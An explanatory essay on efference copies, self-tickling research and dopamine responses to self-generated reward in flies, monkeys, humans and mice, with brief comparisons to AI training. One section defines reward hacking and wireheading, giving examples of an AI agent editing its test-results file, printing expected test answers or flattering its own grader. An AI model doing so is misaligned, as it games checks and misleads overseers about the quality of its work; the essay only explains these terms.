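# Efference copies, self-prediction and self-generated reward in animals and AI systems

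## What is an efference copy, and what is self-generated reward?

An efference copy is a copy of a motor command, sent to other parts of the brain while the command goes to the muscles. An animal can use this copy to predict what its own movement will make it see, hear or feel, and can discount that part of its sensory input. Self-generated reward is reward that an agent brings about by acting on the world, stimulating its own reward signal, or approving of its own work.

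Reward makes the behaviour that led to it more frequent, so an agent that can produce its own reward would seem to have little reason to do anything else. Most animals do not live that way, but rats can come close. When pressing a bar stimulates certain sites in their brains, they often choose the bar over food and sex (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*). Most animals may avoid this because the brain subtracts the part of self-generated reward that it could predict, as it does with self-generated sensation. This subtraction is easiest to follow in the senses, where the evidence is oldest.

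### How the subtraction works

People move their eyes about twice a second. Each movement sweeps the whole image across the retina, but the world appears to stay still. *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements* (Sommer and Wurtz, 2008) compares this with a guard watching a room through a video camera. When the guard turns the camera, the picture jumps and the guard is briefly disoriented. The brain avoids this disorientation because it has advance notice of each eye movement. Hermann von Helmholtz argued for a similar idea in the nineteenth century, but strong experimental evidence came only in 1950, from two groups working independently.

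Physiologists around 1950 mostly asked which movement a given stimulus sets off. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) instead asked what the nervous system does with the stimulation that a movement causes (opening passage quoted in Hoffmann, 2018). They called this stimulation reafference, as opposed to exafference, which comes from outside. A person who shakes a branch and a person who holds a branch in the wind get much the same signals from the skin and joints of the hand, so those signals alone are not enough to distinguish reafference from exafference.

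Their best-known experiment used a fly in a cylinder lined with vertical stripes. When the cylinder turns, the fly reflexively turns with it. When the cylinder stands still and the fly turns of its own accord, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, so the same reflex should turn it back, yet the fly turns without trouble. To test whether the reflex switches off during voluntary movement, Mittelstaedt twisted the fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of the body and fixed it there, which swapped left and right. If the reflex were off, this would have made no difference, but once the fly began to turn, it kept circling.

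The explanation that von Holst and Mittelstaedt gave runs as follows. The command to turn leaves a copy in the nervous system. The copy yields a prediction of the visual motion that the turn should produce (a mechanism that makes such a prediction from a command is now known as a forward model). The nervous system subtracts the prediction from what the eyes deliver, and treats the remainder as news of the outside world:

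perceived signal = sensory input − prediction from one's own command

Hershberger (1998) gives a numerical example of the fly in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*. When the fly turns anticlockwise at a speed of 1 in a still cylinder, the resulting motion across its eyes counts as +1. The prediction from the efference copy is also +1, so the remainder is 0 and the reflex has nothing to respond to. If the fly's head is twisted, the same turn produces an input of −1, but the prediction is still +1, so the remainder is −1 − (+1) = −2. Subtraction has doubled the size of the signal instead of removing it, and the negative sign means the reflex turns the fly further in the direction it was already going.

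In the second group, which was American, Roger Sperry rotated one of a swellfish's eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish circled too. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how he then removed one part of the brain after another. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum that received signals from the rotated eye. Sperry inferred that this region combines vision with a signal derived from the motor command, which he called a corollary discharge.

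### How good the evidence is

The circling is weaker evidence for a copy than textbook accounts suggest. Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the fly's behaviour did not require one, as Heisenberg and Wolf (1979) note in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*. The fly could instead add an urge to turn to a reflex that stays on all the time. In a normal fly, the reflex would resist the turn without preventing it. With the head reversed, the reflex would reinforce the turn, and the fly would circle without a copy. The experiment therefore rules out a reflex that switches off, but it can't distinguish a copy from this simple combination of urge and reflex. Sperry's fish seems open to the same reading, since the tectum also receives the eye's own signals, and removing it would stop the circling on either account.

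Heisenberg and Wolf ran a better test. They glued fruit flies to a meter that measured the twisting force of each attempted turn, while a motor moved the surroundings. During a brief attempted turn, the flies did not react when the scene moved as their own turn would have moved it, but they reacted quickly and vigorously when it moved the opposite way. If their reflex to visual motion had stayed on during the turn, they would have reacted to both motions, and if it had switched off, they would have reacted to neither.

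Later recordings from nerve cells that respond to horizontal motion across the fly's eye support this but also complicate it. *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* (Fischer and Schnell, 2022) reports that when a fly turns spontaneously, a copy acts on these cells with the right sign to counteract the motion that the turn produces. When the fly swerves to escape an approaching object, the copy works more by muting the response than by subtracting the expected motion. It suppresses the response during turns in either direction, and only in some of the cells.

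The evidence in monkeys comes from a task that requires the animal to know how its eyes have just moved. Two lights flash in turn, and the monkey must then look, in complete darkness, to where each had been, one after the other. The right direction for the second movement depends on where the first one ended. Sommer and Wurtz used a drug to silence a relay in the thalamus, on a pathway that carries signals about eye movements to the frontal cortex. Simple eye movements stayed as fast and accurate as before, but the second movement now compensated for 39 percent of the trial-to-trial variation in the first, down from 97 percent. The average error was much smaller than a total loss of the efference copy would have caused, which suggests that either the drug missed part of the pathway or the brain has other routes for the signal.

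Hershberger rejects the whole hypothesis for a reason that bears on any scheme of this kind. The subtraction is only as accurate as the prediction of the actual sensation, and that accuracy drifts, for example when muscles tire. To correct the drift, the brain would need to know how much of its input it had caused, which is what the copy was supposed to reveal. I think this problem is real but narrower than he suggests.

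Outside events that are not timed to an animal's commands average out over many movements, and whatever recurs with every command is the animal's own doing. African mormyrid fish, which emit electric pulses, learn a "negative image" of their self-generated input in this way, as Fukutomi and Carlson describe. His objection still holds when an outside event reliably follows each act, because averaging cannot then separate the effects of the act from the event.

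A mormyrid's own electric pulse is noise when the fish listens for other fish, but it is useful when the fish senses nearby objects by the distortions in its electric field. Fukutomi and Carlson therefore use "efference copy" only for a signal that subtracts self-generated input, and "corollary discharge" for any signal from the motor system that alters sensory processing, including one that enhances it. Many authors treat the terms as synonyms. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, add that the copy is seldom a literal one, since it can leave the motor system at several levels and reach the sensory system at several levels. The copy does carry detail about the expected sensation. The hearing areas of the brain respond less when people say "ah" than when they listen to a recording of it, but the reduction disappears if experimenters distort the sound as the person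 speaks, which would not happen if the copy only indicated that the person was speaking.

### Reward, value and the reward prediction error

Reward, in the sense used in the study of learning, is whatever has positive value for an agent and makes it repeat what led there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If r(t) is the reward at time t and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

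V(t) = expected value of r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

An agent need not wait for all those rewards to find out that its estimate was wrong. At each step it can compare what it expected with what it got plus what it expects now. The difference is the reward prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

Suppose a light comes on without warning, a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later, and γ is 0.9. An untrained animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the value at the moment of the juice is 1 and no further reward follows, so the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, and the animal learns nothing from the same amount of juice. The light now produces an error instead. Its value is 0.9 and the value just before it was 0, so the error when it arrives is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

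Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in monkeys' dopamine-releasing midbrain neurons. At first, these neurons fired in a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired after the light instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues interpret this firing using the temporal difference algorithm, a method for teaching machines to predict, which was originally inspired by data on animal behaviour.

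The formula for the monkey's dopamine response resembles the fly's subtraction, but the fly's prediction comes from its own command, while the monkey's can come from any reliable cue, including a light that the experimenter controls. So dopamine neurons' lack of response to an expected drop of juice does not show that the brain discounts a reward because the animal caused it. To test that, an experiment has to keep the expectation the same and vary whether the animal causes the reward.

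A reward stays attractive even when its prediction error is zero. In the example, the light keeps its value of 0.9, so an agent that chooses by value will keep choosing it. But a steady reward can't produce further positive errors. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) uses this to explain why animals seek ever better rewards. Each improvement raises the prediction, so the next positive error requires a still better reward. Schultz notes that the mechanism may also cause restlessness and greed.

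Language models are trained on prediction and reward in separate stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of a word in a very large body of text, adjusting it to give the actual next fragment a higher probability. Then the model writes answers or carries out tasks, a scoring procedure turns each result into a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In this second stage, the model is the policy. Many such algorithms also subtract an expected reward, called a baseline, from the actual reward before each update.

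Neither stage requires an efference copy. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, list the copy among several biological mechanisms that mark the boundary between self and world or ground an animal's knowledge, and judge that none of them is central to current AI development. Scherr, Guo and Moraitis (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies*, used the idea for another purpose. They showed a network two versions of a picture and trained it to infer the "action", such as a crop or a mirror flip, that turned one into the other. The copy of the action served as the correct answer, and nothing was subtracted. On a test with 100 image categories, their method reached 71.9 percent accuracy, compared with 70.8 percent for a standard method.

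### Three kinds of self-generated reward

Most self-generated reward comes from an agent's effects on the world. This is ordinary, useful behaviour, as when a rat presses a lever and food drops, or a programming agent writes code that passes its tests. The agent causes the reward, but only through facts that it does not fully control.

An agent can also stimulate its reward signal directly. The rat with an electrode does this, and drugs such as cocaine come close because they prolong dopamine's effect on its target neurons. A program does the equivalent when it overwrites the record of its own score. Subtracting the predicted reward may offer little protection in these cases. Schultz argues that artificially exciting dopamine neurons mimics a positive prediction error. If a current produces the error directly, the error need not shrink as the prediction grows.

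Lastly, the reward can be the agent's own judgement of its work, as when a language model grades its answers and then learns from the grades. This involves no tampering, but the model may have the same faults when grading as when answering, and so give full marks to answers with errors it can't detect.

AI research uses two terms that divide cases differently from these distinctions. Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that the designer did not intend. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent directly controls the reward signal or its measurement. An agent that edits the file containing its test results is wireheading, while one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers is hacking its reward without that direct control. A model that learns to flatter its own grader has hacked its reward if its grades rise but its work does not improve. The terms fit animals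 only loosely, because evolution has no intentions. Schultz makes a similar distinction without using these terms. He excludes drugs of abuse from the rewards that animals evolved to maximise, because the drugs hijack the reward mechanism without reliably serving welfare or fitness.

"Damping" also covers several effects, which researchers measure in different ways. An animal may feel a touch less strongly because it caused the touch, which they measure through people's ratings or the response of sensory areas. Its learning signal may be smaller, which they measure through the firing of dopamine neurons and the animal's later behavior. Or it may enjoy the reward less, for which they have people's reports and, in animals, only indirect signs. Any of these effects can occur without the others. The trained monkey's dopamine neurons don't respond when the juice arrives, but researchers can't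 tell from this whether the juice tastes weaker or is less pleasant. Similarly, people's inability to tickle themselves concerns sensation, and a brain could damp touch thoroughly without reducing self-generated reward.

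## Why can't you tickle yourself?

Charles Darwin thought that a touch tickles only if the person does not know beforehand where it will land, which would explain why people cannot tickle themselves. The usual explanation today is a more exact version of this idea. When people touch their own skin, a forward model uses the efference copy to predict the touch, and the brain weakens the sensation it predicted. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* (Kilteni, 2025) cites a study in which 315 of 322 people showed this weakening.

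Kilteni also warns that the word "tickle" covers two sensations. A feather or an insect on the skin causes a light, itchy tickle (knismesis), which people can easily give themselves. Fast, forceful, repeated pressure on the armpits, sides or soles makes people squirm and laugh (gargalesis), and people can't produce this kind alone. Most experiments on self-touch have used light strokes, or taps that do not tickle at all.

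### The robot experiments

In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith at University College London had people move one robot with their left hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their right palm. Participants rated the strokes they produced themselves as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than identical strokes a robot made on its own.

The experimenters then made the second robot lag behind the first, and ratings of ticklishness rose steadily as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds. The left hand made the same movement and the palm received the same stroke each time, so movement alone could not explain the change. Rotating the path of the stroke away from that of the hand also made the touch more ticklish. In *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith conclude that the further a touch departs from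 the prediction, the less the brain weakens it.

They also scanned the brains of six volunteers, using a simpler touch device made of soft foam on a rod. In two conditions, the foam touched the volunteer's left palm while either the volunteer's right hand or an experimenter moved the rod. In the other two, the volunteer moved the rod without the foam touching the palm, or lay still without being touched. Comparing the four conditions let the group separate the effect of touch from the effect of movement.

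The areas of the cortex that process touch were less active when the volunteers produced the touch themselves. These areas were no more active when a movement led to a touch than when it did not. But part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, was less active when the movement led to a touch. No other region's activity differed between these two conditions, and the group inferred that this part of the cerebellum supplies the prediction.

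The result in the touch cortex would also fit a brain that turns down all touch during movement, so the imaging evidence for a specific prediction depends on the cerebellum result, which came from six people. Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, strengthen that evidence by recording the magnetic fields of 24 people's brains. Activity in the cerebellum and the touch cortex became more closely linked before the self-touch arrived, so the change could not have been a response to the touch.

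### Learning to expect a late touch

If the brain weakens the touches it predicts, a new prediction should change which touches feel weak. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (2019), 30 people tapped a sensor with the right index finger, and a device tapped the left index finger either at once or 100 milliseconds later. After 500 of these taps, they said whether a tap they triggered felt stronger or weaker than a second tap of varying force.

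After practice without a delay, an immediate tap felt weaker than the same tap without movement, but a delayed tap did not. After practice with the delay, the immediate tap felt stronger than before and the delayed tap felt weaker. People who showed a larger change in one tended to show a larger change in the other. In further groups, who practised only with the delay, 50 taps were enough to make the delayed tap feel weaker, but it took 200 for the immediate tap to recover its felt strength.

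The reversal was incomplete, because after practice with the delay neither tap differed clearly from one felt without movement. The effect on ticklishness was even smaller. Thirty other people used two robots to stroke their own forearms, and judged which tickled more, an immediate stroke or one delayed by 150 milliseconds. They chose the delayed stroke 73 percent of the time after ordinary practice, and 65 percent after practice with the delay. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

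These experiments show that people learn when to expect a touch from their own movement. They do not show that the weakening itself is learned, because the participants had felt their own touch all their lives. In *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to show that it could be learned. They trained a neural network to control a simulated robot, using sequences in which an object moved with the robot's hand and others in which it moved independently.

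At first, the responses in the network's sensory layers grew in both situations. With further training, they shrank when the robot itself was moving the object. The equations did not guarantee this. When Idei and colleagues reduced the influence of prior expectations on the sensory layers, the network predicted its training data better, but its responses did not shrink as they normally would. So a system can accurately predict the results of its own actions without reducing its response to them.

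### How much weaker a self-produced touch feels

Researchers often measure the weakening with a force-matching task. A motor presses on a person's left index finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force. People who press on the finger with their other hand press too hard, because their own push feels weaker than the motor's. People who set the force with a slider or joystick match it much more closely, even though they also cause the force.

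*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) fits models to several sets of such data. In one set, from 121 people, a push from a person's own finger felt on average 38 percent weaker than the same force set with the slider.

If the brain subtracted its whole prediction from the input, as von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed for the fly, a perfectly predicted touch would disappear. People do feel their own hands, so the brain must leave some of the touch in place. Valè and colleagues compared a model that takes the same amount off every force with one that divides every force by the same factor:

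perceived force = actual force ÷ 1.61

Division fitted the data better than subtraction of a fixed amount. Under the division model, a push of 1 newton feels like about 0.62 newtons and a push of 3 newtons like about 1.86, whereas subtracting a fixed amount would reduce both by the same number of newtons. But the comparison doesn't rule out every kind of subtraction, because a brain that subtracted 38 percent of an accurate prediction would produce the same averages.

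Valè and colleagues also found that people's pushes varied more from trial to trial with a finger than with the slider, even at the same average force. They had expected this from their model, because predicting from the motor command adds noise.

### A brake instead of a prediction

When people tickle rats, the rats make calls at about 50 kilohertz, above the range of human hearing. Some researchers compare these calls to laughter. Ishiyama, Kaufmann and Brecht recorded from the touch cortex of rats while tickling them and while the rats touched themselves. Tickling excited the cortex and set off calls, while self-touch inhibited the cortex widely and suppressed the calls, even when an experimenter was touching the rat at the same time. Self-touch also suppressed calls evoked by stimulating the cortex with a small current. When the researchers blocked inhibition in the cortex with the drug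 gabazine, self-touch no longer suppressed the calls.

*Warum können wir uns nicht kitzeln?* (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, 2019) describes the mechanism as an inhibitory brake in the touch cortex. While an animal touches itself, the brake weakens the response to all touch. The researchers consider this simpler than a forward model because the brain doesn't have to work out which touches are self-produced.

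The gabazine result shows that the suppression acts on the cortex through inhibition, but not what triggers it, and a prediction could also work through inhibition. The brake needs a trigger that is present when a rat touches itself and absent when someone else touches it, since another's touch alone excites the cortex. If that trigger is a signal from the motor system, the two accounts differ mainly in how selective the suppression is. A brain could also use both methods. Flies seem to counteract the expected motion during an ordinary turn but mute their response more broadly during an escape.

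Proelss, Ishiyama and colleagues (2022), in *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, looked for the same effect in people. They recruited 12 volunteers from their own group and its social circle and got usable data from 11. The volunteers came in pairs and tickled each other hard enough to cause laughter. The person being tickled sat still, tickled themselves at the same time, or made a tickling motion close to the skin without touching it, and then rated the other person's tickle from 0 to 10.

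The average rating was 4.97 when people sat still and 3.77 when they moved. It was 3.50 when they touched their own skin and 4.04 when they made the motion without contact. The ratings did not reliably differ between touching the side the other person was tickling and touching the opposite side. They also laughed or cried out less often, in 60 percent of trials instead of 74.5 percent.

If self-touch suppresses ticklishness, that would explain why contact lowered the ratings further. But as Proelss and colleagues admit, it would not explain why moving without contact seemed to lower them at all. Distraction might explain part of both results, because the people who sat still had nothing to do except wait for the tickle, and no condition gave them an unrelated task.

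### Which results separate the accounts

A forward model should weaken only the touch that a movement leads the brain to expect, so someone else's touch elsewhere on the body should feel normal. A general brake should weaken that touch too. The results from the rats and the small human sample fit the brake better, but the practice experiment is harder for it to explain. A brief brake could explain why a touch that comes 100 milliseconds late isn't suppressed, but there is no obvious reason for the suppression to shift once a person has grown used to the delay.

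Self-touch also involves a touch on each hand, and Thomas and colleagues argued in 2022 that the touch on the active hand might mask the touch on the other. They found that when the active hand moved but touched nothing, the touch on the other hand felt stronger. This fitted a theory that the brain amplifies the sensations it expects in order to perceive them more accurately.

Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, found that movement had seemed to strengthen touch only because Thomas and colleagues compared it with cancelled movement, which weakens touch. In the comparison trials, people had prepared to move and then seen a signal not to. Job and Kilteni repeated the experiment with 30 people and added a condition in which participants rested. Touch after the signal to stop felt weaker than touch at rest, while touch during a movement without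 contact felt the same as at rest.

In another of their experiments, thirty blindfolded people tapped a sensor above the left index finger, and each tap triggered a touch on that finger. In a fifth of the trials, the sensor had silently moved out of the way, so the active finger met nothing. The touch still felt weaker than at rest, though the weakening was about a third smaller than with contact. A brake that depends on actual contact can't explain this, because only the movement and the expectation that came with it could have weakened the touch in those trials. Job and Kilteni attribute the smaller effect to people's surprise at missing the sensor. Contact may also contribute, as Proelss and colleagues' ratings suggest.

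Experiments in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (2022) show that touching both hands at once without any movement does not weaken the sensation. Valè and colleagues tested whether effort in the pressing finger causes the suppression, using data from a device that halved, preserved or doubled each push before passing it to the other finger. People had to press much harder when the device halved the push, so if effort caused the suppression, it should have been strongest there. Instead, the touch was weakened by nearly the same factor in all three conditions (1.18, 1.20 and 1.19).

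Some findings still count against a precise prediction. Van Doorn and colleagues gave people goggles that showed the view from a camera on the experimenter's head, so that the experimenter's hand seemed to be their own. Van Doorn told Discover magazine that, according to current thinking, people should have been able to tickle themselves under this illusion, but they could not. But the goggles did not change the command to move or the timing of the touch. *Vision Fine-Tunes Predictions of Bimanual Self-Touch* (2026) reports that vision sharpens such predictions. People can also predict self-touch with their eyes closed, though, so a forward model could still have predicted the touch during the illusion.

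*Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (2025) raises a newer challenge. It attributes the effects of action on perception to regression to the mean, the pull of uncertain judgements towards an average. Valè and colleagues had found a similar pull in people's memory for forces. Because it affects the finger and the slider alike, they compared the two at the same target force. People still pressed much harder with the finger. Regression to the mean therefore does not seem to explain force matching, though it may explain results from other tasks.

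Prediction is the better explanation for taps and presses. For tickling that makes people laugh, there is much less evidence, and it tends to favour the brake. Kilteni points out that people who try to tickle their own armpits usually feel no tickle at all, which a drop in intensity of about 38 percent does not obviously explain. As of her review, no brain-imaging study had compared tickling oneself in this way with being tickled by someone else. Kilteni also co-authored several of the recent studies that favour prediction, so it would help if another group tested whether practice with a delay changes laughter.

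### Schizophrenia and schizotypal traits

Some people with schizophrenia hear voices, or feel that someone else is making their movements (a passivity experience). A faulty forward model could contribute to both, because actions that the brain failed to predict would seem to come from outside. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith proposed that the predictive mechanism is abnormal in people with these symptoms. According to Kilteni's review, these patients find their own touch about as ticklish as someone else's. So do people without a diagnosis who score high on schizotypal traits, such as unusual perceptions and beliefs, whereas people with low scores find their own touch less ticklish.

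The difference is smaller in force-matching tests. Valè and colleagues estimated that self-produced force felt about 27 percent weaker to patients with schizophrenia and about 41 percent weaker to people of similar age without it. The groups were small, and the uncertainty range for the difference barely excluded zero.

These results fit a forward model that predicts poorly, but they would also fit a brain that predicts well and uses the prediction less, or one with weaker inhibition. Valè and colleagues note that damage to the cerebellum can't fully explain how much people weaken touch, because older people weaken it more than younger people do. The findings also provide little evidence about laughter, since at least one of the schizotypy studies used soft foam on the palm, which produces the light tickle that most people can partly give themselves.

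### Is self-touch less rewarding?

Most of these experiments measured how strong or ticklish a touch felt, not how pleasant it was. In the first robot experiments, though, people also rated their own strokes as less pleasant. In the scanner, self-touch produced less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Writing in Scientific American, the London researchers describe this as a region that processes pleasant information, and cite evidence that rats will work to stimulate it electrically. But the region has many other functions, and people may have liked their own strokes less because they felt them less strongly.

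Tickling isn't clearly a reward for people either. In one study of 84 people that Kilteni cites, about a third enjoyed being tickled, a third were neutral and a third disliked it. People who dislike it still laugh, and laughter from tickling differs from joyful laughter in its sound and the accompanying brain activity.

Rats give better evidence that tickling can be rewarding. Science in the Classroom's *If you give a rat a tickle* describes how they approach the hand that tickles them and make spontaneous leaps that Ishiyama and Brecht call jumps for joy. In the later study with Kaufmann, rats learned to poke their noses into an opening to be tickled, but they sometimes broke off, fled, froze or gave alarm calls.

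The rats' calls are a poor guide to how much reward they lose when they touch themselves. In *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus*, Shimoju (2026) stroked male rats, which made them give 50-kilohertz calls and seek more stroking. When she silenced a part of the thalamus that passes touch signals to the cortex, the rats sought the stroking less but called as before. If seeking can change without calling, a rat's silence when it touches itself does not show that the touch has lost its value.

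A rat that pokes its nose into the opening causes its own tickling, just as a rat that presses a lever causes its own food to arrive. The rat kept poking, which suggests that causing the tickle had not removed its appeal. Similarly, a force does not feel much weaker to people when they set it with a slider, and a touch feels as strong as usual when their own movement triggers it but they expect no contact. The brain seems to weaken the touch it expects from one part of the body meeting another, not everything that an action causes. A food pellet from a lever press is more like the force from the slider, so the research on touch gives little reason to expect the brain to discount it.

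## Does the brain damp reward that an animal gives itself?

The dopamine response to a food pellet shrinks when an animal has earned the pellet by pressing a lever. The response also shrinks when the press makes the animal's dopamine neurons fire instead of delivering food. The best evidence comes from Hollon, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Nigrostriatal dopamine signals sequence-specific action-outcome prediction errors*.

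The experiment used mice whose dopamine neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so light from an implanted optical fibre made the neurons fire. The fibre sat above the substantia nigra, a midbrain area. Dopamine neurons there supply the dorsal striatum, which helps animals learn and choose actions. Pressing one lever triggered one second of rapid flashes, while pressing another did nothing. A carbon-fibre electrode in the striatum measured how dopamine release changed over fractions of a second.

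The mice learned to press the working lever and rarely touched the other. To check that they were pressing for the stimulation, the researchers let six of them work normally for half an hour and then delivered stimulation at the same rate whether or not the mice pressed. The mice then pressed much less, which they would not have done if pressing had become a habit.

In the main experiment, each mouse first stimulated itself. The levers then retracted, and five minutes later the equipment repeated the same stimulations with the same timing. All nine mice released less dopamine when they stimulated themselves than during the playback, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of them individually.

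Dopamine neurons release less dopamine when one stimulation closely follows another, but matching the timing made this effect the same in both phases. The playback came second, so if the neurons had tired, the passive stimulations would have released less dopamine, not more.

### What the follow-up tests rule out

A smaller response could mean that the neurons become less excitable while a mouse is working. To test this, Hollon and colleagues made a random fifth of the presses fail. The mouse pressed, no light came, and dopamine fell below its resting level. Less excitable neurons would not produce such a dip, because there was no stimulation for them to respond to. The press itself must set off some inhibition, as in the subtraction that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed for the fly:

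dopamine response = effect of the stimulation − prediction from the press

When the stimulation fails, only the negative term remains. The dip had a similar time course to the difference between self-stimulation and playback, and mice with a larger difference also had a larger dip (correlation 0.87).

Some dopamine neurons pause briefly when an animal moves, but movement probably doesn't explain the dip, because presses on the lever that had never worked didn't produce one.

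In another test, the stimulation came five seconds late after a fifth of the presses. Dopamine dipped when the stimulation usually came, and the late stimulation then released as much dopamine as stimulation delivered without a press. The mouse had caused the late stimulation too, so causing a reward is not enough to damp the response to it. The reward also has to come when the animal expects it, just as a tap on the finger feels weaker only at the delay a person has got used to. However, five seconds is a long delay, and the mice may not have connected the late stimulation with their press.

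The researchers also made some stimulations last five seconds instead of one. Self-stimulation released less dopamine than playback for about the first second, but by the end of the five seconds the two no longer differed. The brain seems to have subtracted the one second of stimulation it had learned to expect. If it had scaled down the whole response by a fixed proportion, as it seems to do with the force of a person's own push, the gap should have lasted.

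Lastly, four mice pressed a lever for sucrose pellets. Their dopamine response on picking up a pellet was smaller when they had earned it than when the dispenser delivered pellets on the same schedule a day or two later. So the damping also occurs with food, not just when neurons are stimulated with light, although four mice is a small sample.

### Efference copy or learned expectation?

Hollon and colleagues suggest that the suppression has much in common with an efference copy. They trained other mice to press the left lever and then the right. The complete sequence suppressed dopamine, but a press on the right lever alone did not, even when it unexpectedly triggered stimulation. They take this as evidence for a "learned, sequence-level efference copy", which represents the whole sequence rather than its separate movements.

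Their data show that a mouse learns to expect stimulation at a particular moment after a particular act. To form that expectation, the brain needs some sign that the act has taken place. That sign could be a copy of the motor command, but it could also be the feel and click of the lever. Hollon and colleagues reply that the useless lever gives much the same feedback, and that the right lever feels the same whether or not the mouse has just pressed the left one. But the levers were in different places, and a mouse that remembered pressing left could treat the click on the right as its cue. Settling the matter would require blocking the motor signal while leaving the sensory feedback intact, as Sommer and Wurtz did for eye movements in monkeys.

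One detail does suggest that the signal depends on the act of pressing. Extra presses during a stimulation deepened the suppression, even though they had no effect on the stimulation and the mice had had days to learn this. Extra presses after a failed stimulation also prolonged the dip. An accurate prediction of the outcome should not change with a useless press, so the mechanism may be cruder than such a prediction.

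A larger gap in the evidence is that the mouse could not predict the passive stimulations. To show that the brain discounts reward because the animal caused it, an experiment would have to make both kinds of stimulation equally predictable, for example by sounding a tone just before each passive one.

Other results make it unlikely that the brain damps reward specifically because the animal caused it. When mice that had learned the left-right sequence unexpectedly received a stimulation after the left press, they released more dopamine than during playback, even though they had caused the stimulation themselves, as in the main experiment. The increase was significant in five of the eight mice, and none showed a significant decrease.

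Cues that the animal does not produce can also reduce the dopamine response. In *Accumbal Dopamine Release Tracks the Expectation of Dopamine Neuron-Mediated Reinforcement*, Covey and Cheer (2019) gave mice a cue when self-stimulation became available. According to Hollon and colleagues, the stimulation came to release less dopamine while the cue released more. Schultz and colleagues had found the same shift in monkeys that learned to expect juice after a light. An animal's own action may simply be an unusually good cue, since the reward follows it quickly and reliably.

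In the mouse experiments, the brain's prediction reduced the dopamine that the light released, even though the light excited the dopamine neurons directly. It also reduced firing in the one dopamine neuron that Hollon and colleagues could identify and record. The inhibition must be strong to counteract a stimulus that acts on the neurons themselves, but the mice still released dopamine when they stimulated themselves, after an average of 11 days of training.

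### Earlier experiments in rats

Older work had suggested a larger effect. For *Dissociation of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens from intracranial self-stimulation* (1999), Garris, Kilpatrick and colleagues implanted stimulating electrodes in rats and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum with a large role in motivation. Rats learned to stimulate themselves only if the current could release dopamine there. In these rats, current delivered by the experimenters always released dopamine, but the researchers rarely detected any when the rats delivered the current themselves. They suggested that dopamine might signal novelty or the expectation of reward rather than reward itself.

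*Extracellular dopamine dynamics in rat caudate-putamen during experimenter-delivered and intracranial self-stimulation* (Kilpatrick et al., 2000) reports a similar decline in dopamine release in the dorsal striatum once rats began to press for the stimulation themselves. Untrained rats that passively received stimulation on a matched schedule did release dopamine.

The near-disappearance was partly a measurement problem. In *Dopamine Dynamics during Continuous Intracranial Self-Stimulation*, Rodeberg, Johnson and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with the original electrode setting and with more sensitive ones. With the original setting, 56 percent of the rats' stimulations seemed to release no dopamine. With a setting about three times as sensitive, they missed only one release in 488. Dopamine release still fell, averaging 44 percent of the first stimulation's release in the first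 session and 23 percent in a second session half an hour later.

Some of this fall may have had nothing to do with expectation. Montague, McClure and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Gain Control of Dopamine Delivery in Freely Moving Animals*, recorded the press patterns of self-stimulating rats and used them to time stimulation in other rats, which had no control over the current. Dopamine release rose and fell with the spacing of the stimulations, and it gradually declined when they came every five seconds. The researchers' model, which does not include expectation of reward, reproduced such changes with one process that briefly boosts release after each nerve impulse and two that depress it, one of them for many minutes.

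However, exhausted neurons can't be the whole explanation. In rats recorded with the original setting, the animals' own presses often released too little dopamine to detect late in the first session. When Rodeberg and colleagues delivered a stimulation themselves after that session, it released about 71 percent as much dopamine as the first self-stimulation had. But a short rest may have helped the neurons recover, so Hollon and colleagues' matched playback remains the better comparison.

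Cheer and colleagues (2005), in *Simultaneous dopamine and single-unit recordings reveal accumbens GABAergic responses*, seemed to contradict the early reports when they found that self-stimulation did release dopamine in the accumbens. This conflicts with the claim that release nearly vanishes, but not with the claim that it shrinks. They also reported similar responses to passive stimulation, which is harder to reconcile with a strong effect of expectation. But they were mainly studying which transmitters change the firing of accumbens neurons, and they stimulated a bundle of fibres that use several. Most of the changes in firing persisted when they blocked dopamine receptors.

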